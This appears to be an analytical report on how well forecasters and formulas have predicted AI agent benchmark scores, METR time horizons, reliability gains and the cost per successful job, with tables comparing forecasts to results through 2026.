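On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to approach 90% quickly because the record was rising fast. The models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required one system to solve more than all of them combined. But on Cybench, many respondents didn't extend the existing trend. Some also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

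Respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 answered the benchmark questions about as accurately as those who expected it later.

The forecasting site Metaculus hosted the same OSWorld question, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025*. The latest estimate shown there is 71.9%, less than a percentage point from the result. Only 12 people took part, and an estimate made late in the year would have needed little foresight because Agent S3 had already reached 69.9% by October.

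### Predicting scores from a formula

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, replaced judgement with a calculation in two steps. Their measure of general ability was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. First they fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time:

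Elo = c × date + d

Then they fitted an S-curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × Elo + b)))

The middle step lets the forecast use more data, because every leading model has a release date and a rating, but only some have a score on a given agent benchmark.

Before forecasting, the researchers compared six versions of the method on 38 older models. They split the models into four groups by release date, fitted each version to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fitting data and repeated the process. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, measured as the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. PC-1, another measure of general ability, is a weighted combination of a model's scores on several benchmarks.

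| Middle step | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best combination, release date and Elo, because both are public for nearly all leading models. But they had tested it on exams in subjects such as mathematics and science, not on tasks that require an agent to act, so the 9.5-point error was at best a rough guide to the errors they could expect on agent benchmarks.

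One forecast for January 2026 was for models in a simple harness, and the other was for the best public harnesses. The results below are the year-end records from the AI Digest survey.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13 |

The formula's forecasts and the survey respondents' forecasts were both six or seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the respondents' forecast was much more accurate than the formula's, but the comparison somewhat favors them because the formula's forecast assumed a simple harness and the result covers only five of the seven problems.

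The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer. That could explain the results on Cybench and RE-Bench. Harnesses may also have mattered. Developers had put a lot of work into harnesses for SWE-bench Verified, where one model scored about 33% in the researchers' simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. They had put far less into harnesses for Cybench, so the past scores used in the formula reflected little of what a better harness could add.

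### Time horizons at the end of 2026

Forecasters have since shifted to predicting METR's time horizons for software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May about the 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records.

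| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. This had already reached the public's forecast for the whole year and was less than half an hour below the other two groups' forecasts. Those two groups' medians will be too low unless progress almost stops for the rest of the year.

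The experts' two answers also imply very different growth rates. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, the long-run rate METR reported in 2025. Reaching 8 hours by the end of 2030 would then require doubling only about every three years. The typical expert seems to have expected a sharp slowdown just after 2026, although medians of separate questions needn't form one consistent forecast.

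The AI Futures Project's grading post says that progress at the speed of *AI 2027* would bring the 80% horizon to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That is 35 times the experts' median. To reach 120 hours from METR's May figure, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. METR may be unable to settle this precisely with its current tasks, but a result anywhere near 120 hours looks very unlikely.

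Several people who follow these measurements closely have still found their forecasts too cautious in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisited software forecasts from 14 January and found them much too conservative only a month later. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes its dates as slightly earlier still.

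### Forecasts of use

OSWorld scores are weak evidence of whether people will let an agent work alone. Epoch AI thinks even a near-perfect score would show only that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Alongside its forecast of a 65% score, *AI 2027* predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would be impressive in selected examples, "in practice unreliable" and not widely used. For early 2026, it described a model resembling a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management" that was bad at even simple long tasks.

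These descriptions have held up well. The best model completed about a fifth of the long workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026, which supports the second description. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated most of their descriptive predictions as on pace, and thought programming agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. But they were grading their own predictions. Wording like "in practice unreliable" is also loose enough to fit both an agent that fails on a tenth of its jobs and one that fails on half.

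The scenario also has people gradually allowing agents to make small purchases without approval "over the next few years". It doesn't say how small the purchases are or what share of users would allow them, so almost any outcome would fit. Its clearest forecast of something like unattended office work is a cheap AI remote worker that goes on sale in July 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace. If the whole scenario ran at that rate, the product would arrive in autumn 2028.

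Revenue is the closest measure of use that forecasters have predicted in numbers. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* came closer, forecasting $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Customers were evidently getting more out of AI than most respondents had expected. But these totals don't measure how reliable agents are, because they include revenue from chatbots and because a programmer pays the same whether they check every line an agent writes or none.

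Forecasters who disagree about unattended work mostly disagree about which past trend to trust.

### Extending the doubling times

The forecast in *AI 2027* depends partly on the assumption that time horizons will keep doubling at least as fast as they have. METR found that they doubled every seven months in 2019–2025 and about every four months from 2024. The table projects time horizons at both rates, starting from METR's May 2026 estimates of 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%.

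| Length of software task and success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week, 50% | Autumn 2026 | Early 2027 |
| One working month, 50% | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One working week, 80% | Summer 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| One working month, 80% | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

The record supports this position more than it supports forecasts of an early slowdown. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a doubling time of roughly three and a half months in 2025 and several consecutive models that beat expectations.

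That researcher's claim covers software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, but the results of much office work are not. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Closing that gap takes five to seven doublings, which adds about two years to the dates in the first column and three to four years to those in the second. Even then, 80% reliability is well below what most unattended jobs require.

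### Equal work for every nine

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance system, argues from that experience that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, so going from 99% to 99.9% is about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

This view implies the same kind of exponential curve as a fixed halving time, though people often treat it as pessimistic. If developers do the same amount of work every year, the error rate falls tenfold at regular intervals, and a tenfold fall takes 3.3 halvings. At OSWorld's halving times of 7 to 11 months, each nine would take two to three years, so an agent at 90% would need four to six more years to reach 99.9%. If companies keep increasing the work they put in, each nine will take less time.

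Karpathy's rule assumes that rare failures are no harder to fix than common ones. Driverless cars took 25 years to go from an impressive demonstration to a public service without drivers. That gives the rule some support, but it is equally consistent with each improvement taking more work than the last. When engineers fix faults one at a time, each new fault takes longer to show up. In the worked example of a reliability-growth curve with b = 0.6, a tenfold cut in the failure rate requires about 300 times as many jobs.

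New models can also fix many faults at once, as GPT-5.5 did on *τ-bench*, but those gains came at success rates between 60% and 80%. Karpathy's argument is about success rates above 90%, and nobody has published a series of results in that range for agents doing real office work.

### Why using a computer may be unusually hard

In *Computer Use* (2025), Yu Su, who works on agents at Ohio State University, compares computer-use agents to the computer vision research of the 1960s. Researchers then had programs that could prove theorems and play draughts, so they expected getting a computer to describe a picture to be an easy summer project, but it took about fifty years. Su saw the same pattern in 2025, when models were earning gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad while computer-use agents completed 30–60% of mostly simple test tasks. He put the success rate needed for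 many unattended uses at around 95%.

Su thinks mathematics and programming are easier because they follow formal rules, whereas each website or program has its own rules, which the screen only partly shows. One shop asks for an address before payment and another after it. The same piece of work is called an "issue", a "ticket" or a "card", depending on the program. An agent also lacks what an employee picks up on the job, such as which approval a purchase needs or which brand a person buys. Su doubts that a single model could learn all of this in advance, and expects agents to need long-term memory and the ability to keep learning while they work. Without these, he warned, they could "kind of work but fall short of true autonomy for years to come".

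Scores on simple tasks have risen faster than one might expect from his explanation. A year later the best single models scored around 86% on OSWorld, and leading models also did well on the unfamiliar tasks of *OSWorld-Pro*. But other results fit his explanation closely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did far worse on iPhone tasks than on Linux tasks of similar length, and agents on *OSWorld 2.0* often lost track of what the task required.

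His position depends on the assumption that training can't cover enough of this variety. Companies could weaken that assumption by writing stored procedures for their own software, or by showing an agent each job once. A good test would be to compare how fast agents' success rates rise on a company's unfamiliar in-house programs and on public benchmarks. His phrase "for years to come" is too vague to grade in 2026.

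### Cost per successful job

Some forecasters ask when an agent will be cheaper than a person, counting failed attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p, and the company checks each attempt and reruns the failures, the average cost of one finished job is

(cost of a run + cost of a check) / p

One forum analysis from 2026 applies this to a job that takes a person a 40-hour week and costs $6,000. Each run costs $704 in computing, plus $1,200 for a person to spend eight hours checking it. The analysis calculates success rates with Hamilton's formula, in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and sets k to 0.7.

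| Agent's 50% horizon | Success on a week-long job | Cost per finished job |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5% | $37,200 |
| 10 hours | 16% | $11,900 |
| 20 hours | 32% | $5,900 |
| 40 hours | 50% | $3,800 |

Checking costs more than compute in every row, so cheaper models alone wouldn't help much. Longer horizons help a great deal, and the agent becomes cheaper than the person while still failing two-thirds of the time. This forecast is for supervised work, since someone spends a full day on every attempt.

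The calculation assumes that checkers catch every failure, that failures do no damage and that a rerun has the same chance of success as the first try. The last assumption is doubtful, since extra tries barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the OSWorld tasks it had failed. If the same is true of week-long jobs, many will never succeed, however often the company reruns them.

The same analysis predicts that agents will have even odds of completing month-long plans in about January 2029. That date doesn't depend on costs. It is when the 50% time horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of work, if it started at five hours in early 2026 and doubled every seven months. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours in May 2026 was already about eight months ahead of that schedule. Starting from 16 hours with the same doubling time moves the date for software tasks to spring 2028.
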